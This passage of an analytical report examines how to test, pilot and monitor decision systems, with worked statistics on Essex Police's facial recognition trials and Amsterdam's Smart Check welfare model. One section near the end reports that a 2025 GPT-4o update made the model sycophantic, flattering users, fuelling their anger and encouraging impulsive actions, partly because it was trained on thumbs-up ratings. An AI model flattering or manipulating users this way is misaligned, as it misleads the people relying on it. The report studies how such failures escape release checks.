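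The force also repeated Corsight's claim to have the lowest "bias differential" of any algorithm tested by NIST, the US standards institute, at 0.0006. The force's revised *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) shows the calculation. In a 2022 test, the software wrongly matched photos of two different people in 0.11% of comparisons for Black women and 0.05% for white women, a difference of 0.06 percentage points, or 0.0006. The rate for Black women is 2.2 times the rate for white women, but the difference is small because both rates are small. Computer Weekly found that in NIST's own breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity, the software's false match rate for the worst group was 113 times the rate for the best group, and that at least 21 other algorithms had a smaller ratio.

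NIST had also compared photos in pairs, as a passport gate does. If software searching a watchlist of 2,000 people simply makes 2,000 separate comparisons, each passer-by has 2,000 chances of a false match. At the rates above, a Black woman would falsely match 2.2 people on the list on average, and a white woman 1.0. A police force would use a much stricter threshold, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they show that a small difference per comparison can become a large one when the software searches a whole list.

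Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, called the assessment "clearly inadequate". Essex Police replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, and that 1.7 million scanned faces had led to only one false alert. Corsight called the article misleading but did not specify which facts were wrong. The force's figure is some evidence that false alerts are rare, but it can't show how many watchlisted people walked past unrecognised, because nobody knows who all the passers-by were. To measure that, testers have to put people on the watchlist themselves and send them past the camera.

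Essex Police had done little such testing before it started using facial recognition. As of January 2025, it had no "formal or detailed" testing to disclose. Jennings describes a two-day trial in July 2024, with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, that produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45.

### What the two teams did

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran their test in February 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras in Chelmsford during a real police deployment. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) instead tested Corsight's software on video recorded in 2022, when 401 people walked through five police deployments so that the laboratory could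 test NEC's software. The 50.7% figure in the table comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

| | Cambridge | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
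| True positive rate | 50.7% | 89% |
| False alerts | Very rare | 0.017% of passers-by, for a watchlist of 18,000 |
| Recognition by ethnicity | Black participants significantly more likely to be recognised | No significant difference |

The laboratory calculated the 0.017% figure from a test with a watchlist of about 180,000 photos, far larger than any force uses. In that test, 0.17% of walks produced a false alert. The laboratory divided this by ten to estimate the rate for a list a tenth as long, which gives a tenth as many chances of a false match. Essex watchlists average about 2,000 photos, and at that size the same method gives roughly one false alert per 51,000 passers-by.

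### Why one team found 51% and the other 89%

Chance explains very little of the 38-percentage-point gap between the two results. The Cambridge figure has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points if each of the 188 actors counts once. The laboratory's participants mostly walked past ten times each, nearly 4,000 walks in all, and its figure has a margin of about 2 points.

The threshold doesn't explain the gap either, since both teams gave results at 55. Even at 63, the laboratory's true positive rate was 83%. But a score of 55 could mean different things in different versions of the software. The laboratory tested a version called Apollo 4, while Jennings describes the Cambridge test as one of "the Corsight algorithm" without naming a version. If Cambridge tested an older version, improvements in the software could explain part of the gap.

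The setting probably matters more. The laboratory had a sharp, front-facing photo of each participant, taken the same day. All five filming days were sunny, and the organisers told people not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Real watchlists include photos that are years old, and February in Chelmsford has less light. A live test can also reveal other problems, such as a badly placed van, while a test on saved video mainly examines the software. The laboratory's true positive rate ranged from 84% to 93% between filming days, a wider range than between ethnic groups. The results don't show how well the software works in dull weather.

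A small piece of evidence from live use fits the Cambridge figure better. After its first false alert, in October 2024, Essex Police reran that day's footage at a threshold of 40 and got nine alerts instead of five. Staff thought the four additional people appeared to be on the watchlist but couldn't be certain. Based on the laboratory's figures, the same change should raise correct alerts by about 7%. One day's footage proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that 89% holds in Essex.

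Jennings counts 350 correct alerts in the force's first 76 deployments. If the system recognises 89% of the watchlisted people who pass it, it would have missed about 43 others in those deployments, compared with about 340 if it recognises 50.7%.

The laboratory's test is better for comparing Corsight's software with NEC's, since both ran on the same video, while the Cambridge test is better for predicting what happens on an Essex street. Repeating the Chelmsford test with Apollo 4, or running Apollo 4 on the Chelmsford footage if it still exists, would show how much of the gap comes from the software version. The force's ethics committee gave similar advice, suggesting that the police bring both teams together to explain why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* concludes that both studies showed the algorithm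 performing "at a high level", but it doesn't include the 50.7% or 89% figures.

### Whether the ethnic difference is real

*Algorithm bias halts Essex Police facial recognition trial* (2026) gives the Cambridge result as a relative difference, with Black people 27% more likely to be recognised than everyone else. Jennings gives an absolute difference of about 10 more people in every 100. If a quarter of the actors were Black and the system recognised 50.7% of actors overall, a 27% advantage would mean it recognised about 60% of Black actors and 47% of the rest, a gap of 13 points. The two descriptions are therefore roughly compatible.

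A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if one at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. Whether a test finds a real difference depends heavily on its size. Suppose the true rates are 50% for one group and 60% for another, and the testers want an 80% chance of getting a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people they need in each group is:

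*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 385 people per group. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples that number.

The Cambridge test had about 47 Black actors and 141 others. If each had walked past once, a real difference of 10 points would have produced a significant result only about one time in five. The significant result therefore probably relies on several walks by each actor. Extra walks help less than extra people, because the software will often have trouble with the same face again. To account for this, the laboratory calculated a rate for each person and then compared the averages.

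Those averages were 90.8% for Black participants and 87.6% for white participants. The gap is 3.2 points, with a 95% range from about −1 to 7. "Not significant" means that this range includes zero. It also includes a gap of 7 points, so the laboratory's result can't establish that the software treats the two groups alike. Any gap is also likely to be smaller when the software recognises nearly everyone.

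The largest gap in the laboratory's results was between Black men, at 94.3%, and white men, at 86.5%. Its test across all six combinations of ethnicity and sex gave a *p*-value of 0.15, so differences at least this large would arise by chance 15% of the time if the groups' true rates were equal. Comparing only Black men and white men, using the published averages and margins, gives a *p*-value of about 0.002, but this is misleading because it comes from picking the highest and lowest groups after seeing the results.

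### What happens when testers compare many groups

Each test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when no real difference exists. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty. If the benefits office tested all 240 of its possible subgroups, it should expect about twelve false alarms from a perfectly fair tool.

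The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance limit by the number of tests. The laboratory ran eight demographic tests at each of the two thresholds it examined most closely, and acknowledged that it had not corrected for this. At a threshold of 40, five of the eight results were significant before correction. The corrected limit is 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006, so the result for recognition by ethnicity, with a *p*-value of 0.043, is no longer significant. The other four all concern false alerts and remain significant, with *p*-values of 0.003 or less.

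For Black and white men, the correction has to cover every pair someone could have picked. Six groups make 15 pairs, and 15 × 0.002 is 0.03, which is still just below 5%. That is stronger evidence of a difference than the overall test suggests. But more of the Black participants attended on 28 July, when the software did best for everyone, so the weather may account for some of the gap. Cambridge found a difference in the same direction with different people in a different place. Together, the studies make it more likely than not that the software recognised Black men more easily, although the size of the difference is uncertain.

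Correcting for many tests means using a stricter limit, so testers miss more real differences. They can reduce this problem by choosing a few comparisons beforehand, such as Black with white participants and women with men. They can still look at the other comparisons, but should treat any differences they find there as a reason for another test.

### Six false matches and seven false alerts

Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people whom the system misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". The force, however, says that neither study found that the algorithm disproportionately misidentified anyone.

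This is easy to check. If each false match independently has a 25% chance of falling on a Black participant, the chance that at least four of six do so is:

15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.038

That is about 4%, just below the usual limit. Even if the assumption held, the result would be fragile, because the chance would be 17% if three of the six people had been Black instead of four. If the false matches occurred mostly at thresholds below 55, the force's statement could also be true of the setting it uses.

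Assuming that false alerts are independent greatly changes the conclusion drawn from the laboratory's data. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts from three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The group averages imply that the woman triggered five of them in ten walks. Black people made up 28% of the participants. If the seven alerts were independent, the chance of six or more falling on Black participants would be about 0.2%. If we count people instead of alerts, the chance of at least two of the three being Black is about 19%. The second calculation is the right one because the woman's five alerts all reflect how the software handles her face, so they are not independent.

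With three people, no test could show much about differences between groups. Lower thresholds produce more false alerts and therefore more evidence. These are the laboratory's false positive rates with its list of about 180,000 photos:

| Threshold | Everyone | Black women | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% | 0% |
| 45 | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0% | 0.23% |
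| 40 | 2.93% | 10.24% | 0.24% | 0.35% |

The difference by ethnicity is significant at 50 and below. It probably persists at 55 but is too small to detect with 401 participants. It may be smaller in Essex, because a third of the faces on the laboratory's watchlist were Black, and the laboratory warns that the make-up of a watchlist can affect who gets false alerts. Essex Police doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so nobody can easily adjust the figures for this.

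### Why pass marks should come before the test

With several thresholds, watchlist sizes, groups and measures to choose from, someone who wants a system to pass can usually find a combination under which it does. They can do this without being dishonest, because once the results are in, there will be a plausible reason to prefer the more favourable measure.

The laboratory set its 5% significance level beforehand and stated its rule for calling the software "equitable", so readers can decide whether they accept it. A significant difference counts against the software only if it has real consequences for people, for example if the worst-off group's false positive rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, a limit suggested in national police guidance. At a threshold of 50, the software meets this rule with a watchlist of 1,800 but not with one of 18,000. The rule also allows large relative differences. At a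 threshold of 45 and a watchlist of 1,800, Black women would face a false alert about once in 2,000 passes and white men about once in 43,000, yet the laboratory's table marks this as equitable.

In explaining its threshold, Essex Police cites the national limit on false alerts but no limit for the share of watchlisted people the system should recognise, or for how far that share may differ between groups. Without these, the force had no agreed way to decide whether the Cambridge result was a failure. It could have written down something like this before either study began:

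- The system must recognise at least 80% of watchlisted participants in a live test in Essex.
- The true positive rates of any two ethnic groups must be within 5 points of each other.
- As in *RISED*, a result whose 95% range includes the limit counts as inconclusive.
- If two studies disagree, the force acts on the worse result until someone has explained the difference.

The 80% and 5-point thresholds are invented, and the force might have good reasons to choose others. The system fails the first requirement on the Cambridge figures. The laboratory's gap of 3.2 points does not settle whether the system meets the second, because the range around that gap extends to 7 points.

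### The pause and the regulator's audit

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025 and has given two reasons. Jennings attributes the pause in one passage to three false alerts in nine days, and in another to the Cambridge findings. When explaining its threshold, the force mentions only the Cambridge study. Both may have contributed, but they call for different remedies.

Of the three false alerts, one came from a watchlist photo of 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a profile photo of a missing child and scored 75.46. None of the laboratory's false alerts scored above 61, but the laboratory had used front-facing photos taken to police standards, so its results don't show how the system handles family snapshots. On its website, Essex Police attributes all its false alerts to poor-quality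 images, although Jennings describes the profile photo as well above the recommended file size. The supplier has since raised the minimum size of face that the system accepts, which should prevent the first kind of error but not necessarily the third.

The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO had begun auditing police use of facial recognition in August 2025, starting with South Wales and Gwent (ICO, 2025). It audited Essex Police that November, with the force's consent (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026). Biometric Update reports that the ICO found "reasonable" assurance on data protection for live facial recognition and "high" assurance for searches of stored images. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the regulator told the force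 to reduce the risks before using the live system again.

A good grade for data protection does not show that the software is accurate or fair. The force could have sound policies for deleting images and still use software that recognises some groups better than others. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) urges all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by who is on the watchlist. By the end of the series, the ICO had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer.

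### Software changes and the decision to keep the threshold

Corsight changed its algorithm during the pause. The force says the supplier "confirmed" that this reduced the disparity, but the force's explanation of the threshold includes no test of the changed version. Reliance on the supplier's claims was also the weak point of the 2025 assessment. If the software now in use is newer than Apollo 4, the laboratory's results apply to an earlier version.

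Cambridge had suggested a threshold below 55. Essex Police consulted Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, whose office had helped commission the laboratory's test. He advised against going above 55 or, except in unusual circumstances, below 50. With the threshold lowered to 51, the system would recognise 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, and he did not think the change was necessarily worthwhile.

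These percentages are hard to compare because the 1.7% applies to the few hundred watchlisted people who pass the cameras, and the 0.23% to the millions who aren't on the list. The 0.23% also appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 photos, so for an Essex watchlist it should be about 90 times smaller. With that adjustment, the laboratory's rates suggest that a threshold of 51 would have produced about 7 more correct alerts and 66 more false ones over the force's first 76 deployments, which scanned almost 2.6 million faces. These rates may exaggerate the false alerts, since they give about 50 at the existing threshold of 55 and the force recorded four. Scaling up from those four gives about 5 more false alerts. Staying at 55 is therefore defensible on the laboratory's figures. If Cambridge is right that the system misses half of the people it should recognise, a lower threshold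 could produce many more correct alerts, and the decision is much less clear.

### The return to use in April 2026

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. It said it was confident that a threshold of 55 was fair, and that it would review alerts and outcomes for signs of disparity. It cites more than 120 arrests before the pause and an analysis of past deployments that found no disparity after an alert, but that analysis leaves out everyone the system missed.

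Big Brother Watch called the episode a "fiasco" and accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value. It also cited a Cambridge finding that the deployments had no noticeable effect on crime. The criticism of the early testing is fair, because the force scanned the public for about six months before the Cambridge test. The group's description of the technology as inaccurate applies much more to the people the system missed in the Cambridge study than to false alerts, which both studies found to be rare at a threshold of 55.

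The two sides also disagree about whether unequal recognition is a harm. Essex Police treats false stops as the central concern, and anyone correctly recognised is on the watchlist. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the cameras is more likely to be identified if Black, which he thought warranted further investigation. By that account, the system is more likely to miss a wanted white man. The watchlists also include missing people, who are put at risk when the system fails to recognise them, and Cambridge found that it recognised women less often than men.

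Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's figures for the deployments since April: 353,000 faces scanned, 57 arrests and no false alerts. When a test of *n* cases produces no errors, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at 3 ÷ *n*, here about 1 in 118,000. That rate is very low, but it assumes that every false alert was recognised as false. The force's website lists 145 alerts from sixteen recent deployments, all counted as correct, but only 118 "positive interventions". It doesn't show whether anyone confirmed the person's identity after the other 27 alerts. For one deployment, it also lists an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alerts.

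None of Corsight's figures concern the disparity that Cambridge found. To find out whether the update worked, the force would need to send another group of actors past the cameras, with enough people in each ethnic group and a pass mark agreed beforehand.

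## Trying the system on live cases before full release

Essex Police had been scanning the public for about six months before anyone measured how many wanted people its system missed. An organisation can find such problems earlier by trying a system on real cases in steps. In a silent run, the system scores cases as they arrive, but the people deciding them don't see the scores. In a pilot, staff act on the scores for a limited time or number of cases. In a staged release, the organisation extends the system gradually and keeps a comparison group on the old process.

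| Trial | What it can show that stored data can't | What it costs the people in it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Whether live data reach the system intact, and how accurate it is on today's cases | Very little, apart from the use of their data |
| Pilot | What staff do with the scores, and what then happens to people | Real checks, delays and mistakes |
| Staged release with a comparison group | Whether people fare better than they would have without the system | The same as a pilot, but for more people |

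### Silent runs

A model can do well on stored cases and fail on live ones. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its ranking score was 0.90 on stored cases, but 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent run on new patients. Doctors don't see the predictions in a silent run, so the failure didn't affect any child's treatment. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent runs.

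Silent runs also expose mistakes in how developers chose their stored cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital records, gives the example of developers who exclude patients based on information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. The benefits office's provider might have made the same mistake by leaving out applications that people later withdrew. The office can't know in advance which applicants will withdraw, so the live tool has to score a kind of case that its developers never tested.

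A hospital often learns later whether a prediction was right, but the benefits office learns this only for applications that officials open. During the silent run, officials would therefore need to make extra checks on a sample of both flagged and unflagged applications. They could do this from the papers on file, without writing to anyone. The office should decide beforehand what to do about any errors found, such as paying people who are owed money.

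Hiding the scores also limits what the office can learn. In a British trial of software for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays, the hospital kept the output from radiologists and reviewed it afterwards. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out that this removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, but also meant that the trial couldn't measure it. *TRIAGE* recommends a separate trial in which staff do see the output, to test whether it changes their decisions or produces so many alerts that they stop paying attention. A silent run at the benefits office also wouldn't show how many people miss the 14-day deadline, because nobody would get a letter.

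According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, hospitals have no standard method for silent runs. A provider's statement that its system has "run in shadow mode" therefore means little without details of how long the run lasted and who checked the outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists useful things to record, including missing data, results by subgroup, and how often the model is run on patients of a kind it wasn't built for.

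### Pilots and the US exemption

A three-month pilot at the benefits office would cover about 5,000 applications. The tool would flag 500 of them, and 350 of those applicants would go through a needless check. If 5% of the 350 missed the deadline, 17 or 18 people would lose payments they were entitled to. During the pilot, the office could switch off the rule that stops payments and count the missed deadlines instead. It would get the same information without anyone losing money they were owed.

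The Office of Management and Budget exempts US agencies' pilots of high-impact AI from the impact assessment and its other required safeguards, on four conditions:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
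4. The agency applies the usual safeguards where practicable.

Some exemption is reasonable, since an agency can't fill in parts of an impact assessment until it has tried the system, but these conditions are loose. They set no maximum number of people or months, and the agency judges what is "possible" and "practicable". An agency piloting a fraud check, for example, could plausibly argue that an opt-out isn't possible, because anyone with something to hide would opt out and the people who remained would not be typical. Applicants would then have to take part in a trial of a system whose effects nobody had assessed. An agency can avoid trialling an unassessed system by writing the assessment before the pilot, with estimates where it has no figures, and correcting it afterwards.

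### Comparison groups

If the benefits office found more errors during its pilot than in the months before, the cause might be something other than the tool, such as a rule change that confused applicants. The office can rule out such causes by assigning applications at random, half to the tool and half to officials who choose cases by experience.

The formula used for the Essex results gives the number of cases the office needs. Suppose 20% of the applications officials pick contain an error, compared with 30% of those the tool picks. For an 80% chance of a significant result, each group needs 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1², or about 290 checked applications. If both methods pick one application in ten, the trial needs 5,800 applications in total. That would take about three and a half months, and comparing subgroups would take much longer.

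*AI as an intervention* warns that randomised trials of medical AI are expensive. For systems with a threshold, *DEPLOYR* suggests a cheaper method that compares people just above the threshold with people just below it. Applicants who score 0.71 and 0.69 are nearly alike, except that only the first group gets a letter. If that group waits 20 days longer for its money, the check is very probably the cause. The result applies only to people near the threshold, so the office couldn't assume that applicants who score 0.95 are affected in the same way.

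### Stopping rules

As with pass marks, the organisation should decide in advance what result will pause or end the pilot, and who has the power to stop it. By the time a pilot goes wrong, someone has usually announced it and spent money on it, which can make it harder to stop.

The benefits office expects 5% of people who undergo a needless check to miss the deadline. In a one-month pilot, about 117 people would have such a check and about 6 would miss the deadline. The office might decide to stop the pilot if 12 people miss it. If the true rate is 5%, this rule would stop the pilot by mistake less than 2% of the time, but if the true rate is 10%, it would stop the pilot only about half the time. In a three-month pilot with 350 needless checks, stopping at 27 missed deadlines would carry about the same risk of a mistaken stop, and would stop the pilot about 94% of the time if the true rate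 is 10%.

However, the office should not wait three months to respond to severe harm such as an eviction. A single case should be enough to pause the pilot until someone has investigated it. The office also needs to keep the old process ready so that it can switch back.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and then abandoned it. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives most of the numbers. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials,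 who ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, in place of the caseworkers. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

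The model used 15 data points. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, they covered applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid data such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. The model gave each data point a score and added the scores, so staff could see how much each one contributed. An application with a total above 0.56 went to the investigators.

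The developers built the model from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases counted as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### The clients' council and the first version

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, members thought treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and they objected to the lack of democratic control. They also thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project, which its data protection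 officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this trial had most of the advantages of a silent run. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
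| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The difference was 70% when measured by the false positive rate, which leaves out people who did warrant investigation. Precision, however, was higher for non-Dutch applicants, so a city could have used the same results to call the model biased against either group.

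The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers for bias too, and found that they made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the data

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers changed how much each past case counted when they built the model. In an invented example, the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom warranted investigation, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom did. If each of the 60 non-Western applicants who warranted investigation counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 counts as one and a quarter, the two groups have equal weighted totals of 50. The Western totals also become 50 and 50 if each of the 40 who warranted investigation counts as one and a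 quarter and each of the other 60 as five-sixths. The weighted data then contain no overall link between nationality and the need for investigation for the model to learn.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The city had tried to correct only nationality bias.

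Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said the model selected cases better than staff did. The city's internal tests had found a 20% improvement in accuracy.

### The pilot's results

The pilot ran between April and August 2023, although sources disagree about the exact months. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time the investigations were real. The bias reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

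Sources disagree about how well the model worked. openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the city investigated more people, while the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed. Lighthouse Reports' finding is better supported because the journalists published the totals behind it. The sources also disagree about whether the model was properly compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have given a much clearer answer.

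Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for a population in which few applications need investigating. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large between the two groups would occur nearly one time in five even if the model treated them alike. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias if the real numbers of mistakes were higher. In its own evaluation, the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

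### Why Amsterdam stopped, and two views of the project

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He had required certainty that the model would not cause unintended discrimination, and the team couldn't provide it. No pilot could have met that condition, because any sample leaves some doubt. A limit on the difference between groups, with a stated margin of error, would have been a more useful test. The project manager wanted about another 12 months to test and improve the model, but the city council backed the decision to stop in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

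One view is that the safeguards worked. The city found bias in a trial without consequences, tried to fix it, found new bias in a short pilot, and stopped before the model affected many more people. It also published enough for outsiders to check its work.

Others think the city should never have begun the project. The clients' council had said so a year before the pilot, and de Zwart argued in November 2023 that the city still hadn't shown that it needed the model. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, compare Amsterdam with Rotterdam, which had used a similar model. They think Amsterdam developed its model more carefully, but they found no explanation of why it chose machine learning or why it had not considered methods that are easier to explain, such as fixed rules. One city councillor thought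 the money might have been better spent on staff who could talk to people in person.

The two views are compatible. The pilot served its purpose, but the city could have examined the need for the model and the alternatives in 2019, without scoring any applicants. The city's consultation also came too late to affect that choice. The council's advice improved the list of variables, but the council mainly objected to the project itself.

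Ending the project did not remove bias from the process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city was going back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. In a 2024 letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), the city announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out how far bias affects enforcement. Random checks would have been just as useful before Smart Check, because they would have given the city data that didn't depend on whom caseworkers suspected.

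### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a general-purpose model then used in ChatGPT, and the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had a comparison group, which Amsterdam may have lacked, but unlike Amsterdam it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

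The new version did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests. The company then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

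People often like being agreed with, so their approval was poor evidence that the model was behaving well. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. The comparison was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause it. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

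OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it still had that version in working order. But because it had gone from a small test to a full release in two days, many more people used the faulty version than would have if it had paused at, say, a tenth of its users.

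OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user comparisons look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. These changes address the causes it identified, but the company didn't say how much unease among testers would block a release. The benefits office could make it a rule to pause its own pilot if two officials independently report that the tool's choices look wrong, and to resume only after someone outside the project has read the cases.

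## Monitoring the system in use

A pilot lasts a few months, but an organisation may use a decision system for years. The system's performance can get worse in that time even if nobody changes the model. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, call this a "silent failure" because the system keeps producing scores and nothing warns the staff who rely on them.

### What changes, and what reveals it

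| What changes | Example in the benefits office | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| The people | A large employer moves its staff to weekly pay | The mix of applicants, the spread of scores, the number of flags |
| The data feeds | The link to payroll records fails, and the software enters missing earnings as zero | Missing or outdated fields, a sudden jump in one field |
| The software | The provider installs a new version | Different scores for a fixed set of old applications |
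| Staff habits | Officials accept the tool's choices without reading the payslips | Minutes per check, overrides |
| The use of the output | A manager starts using the score to decide whose claim to process last | New users in the access log, complaints about delays |

An official overrides the tool by rejecting its choice, for example by closing a flag without a check. If overrides become more common, the tool may be choosing badly. If they become rarer, the tool may have improved, or officials may have stopped thinking about its choices. The office could find out which by mixing in a few old flags it knows are wrong and counting how many the officials reject.

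Appeals and complaints can reveal problems that don't appear in the data, such as the 14-day deadline in the letter. But people appeal only if they know about a decision and have the energy to contest it, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the system is working well. Successful appeals are more informative. If most of last month's came from school cleaners, reading them for an hour may explain more than a statistical test would.

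Fernández-Narro and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distribution shift. The inputs can change, such as when more applicants are paid weekly. The outcome can become more or less common, such as when a clearer form prevents errors. The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, for example if a new rule means that a previously harmless gap in someone's earnings now counts as an error. The office can see changed inputs as soon as applications arrive, but it needs the results of checks to recognise the other two changes.

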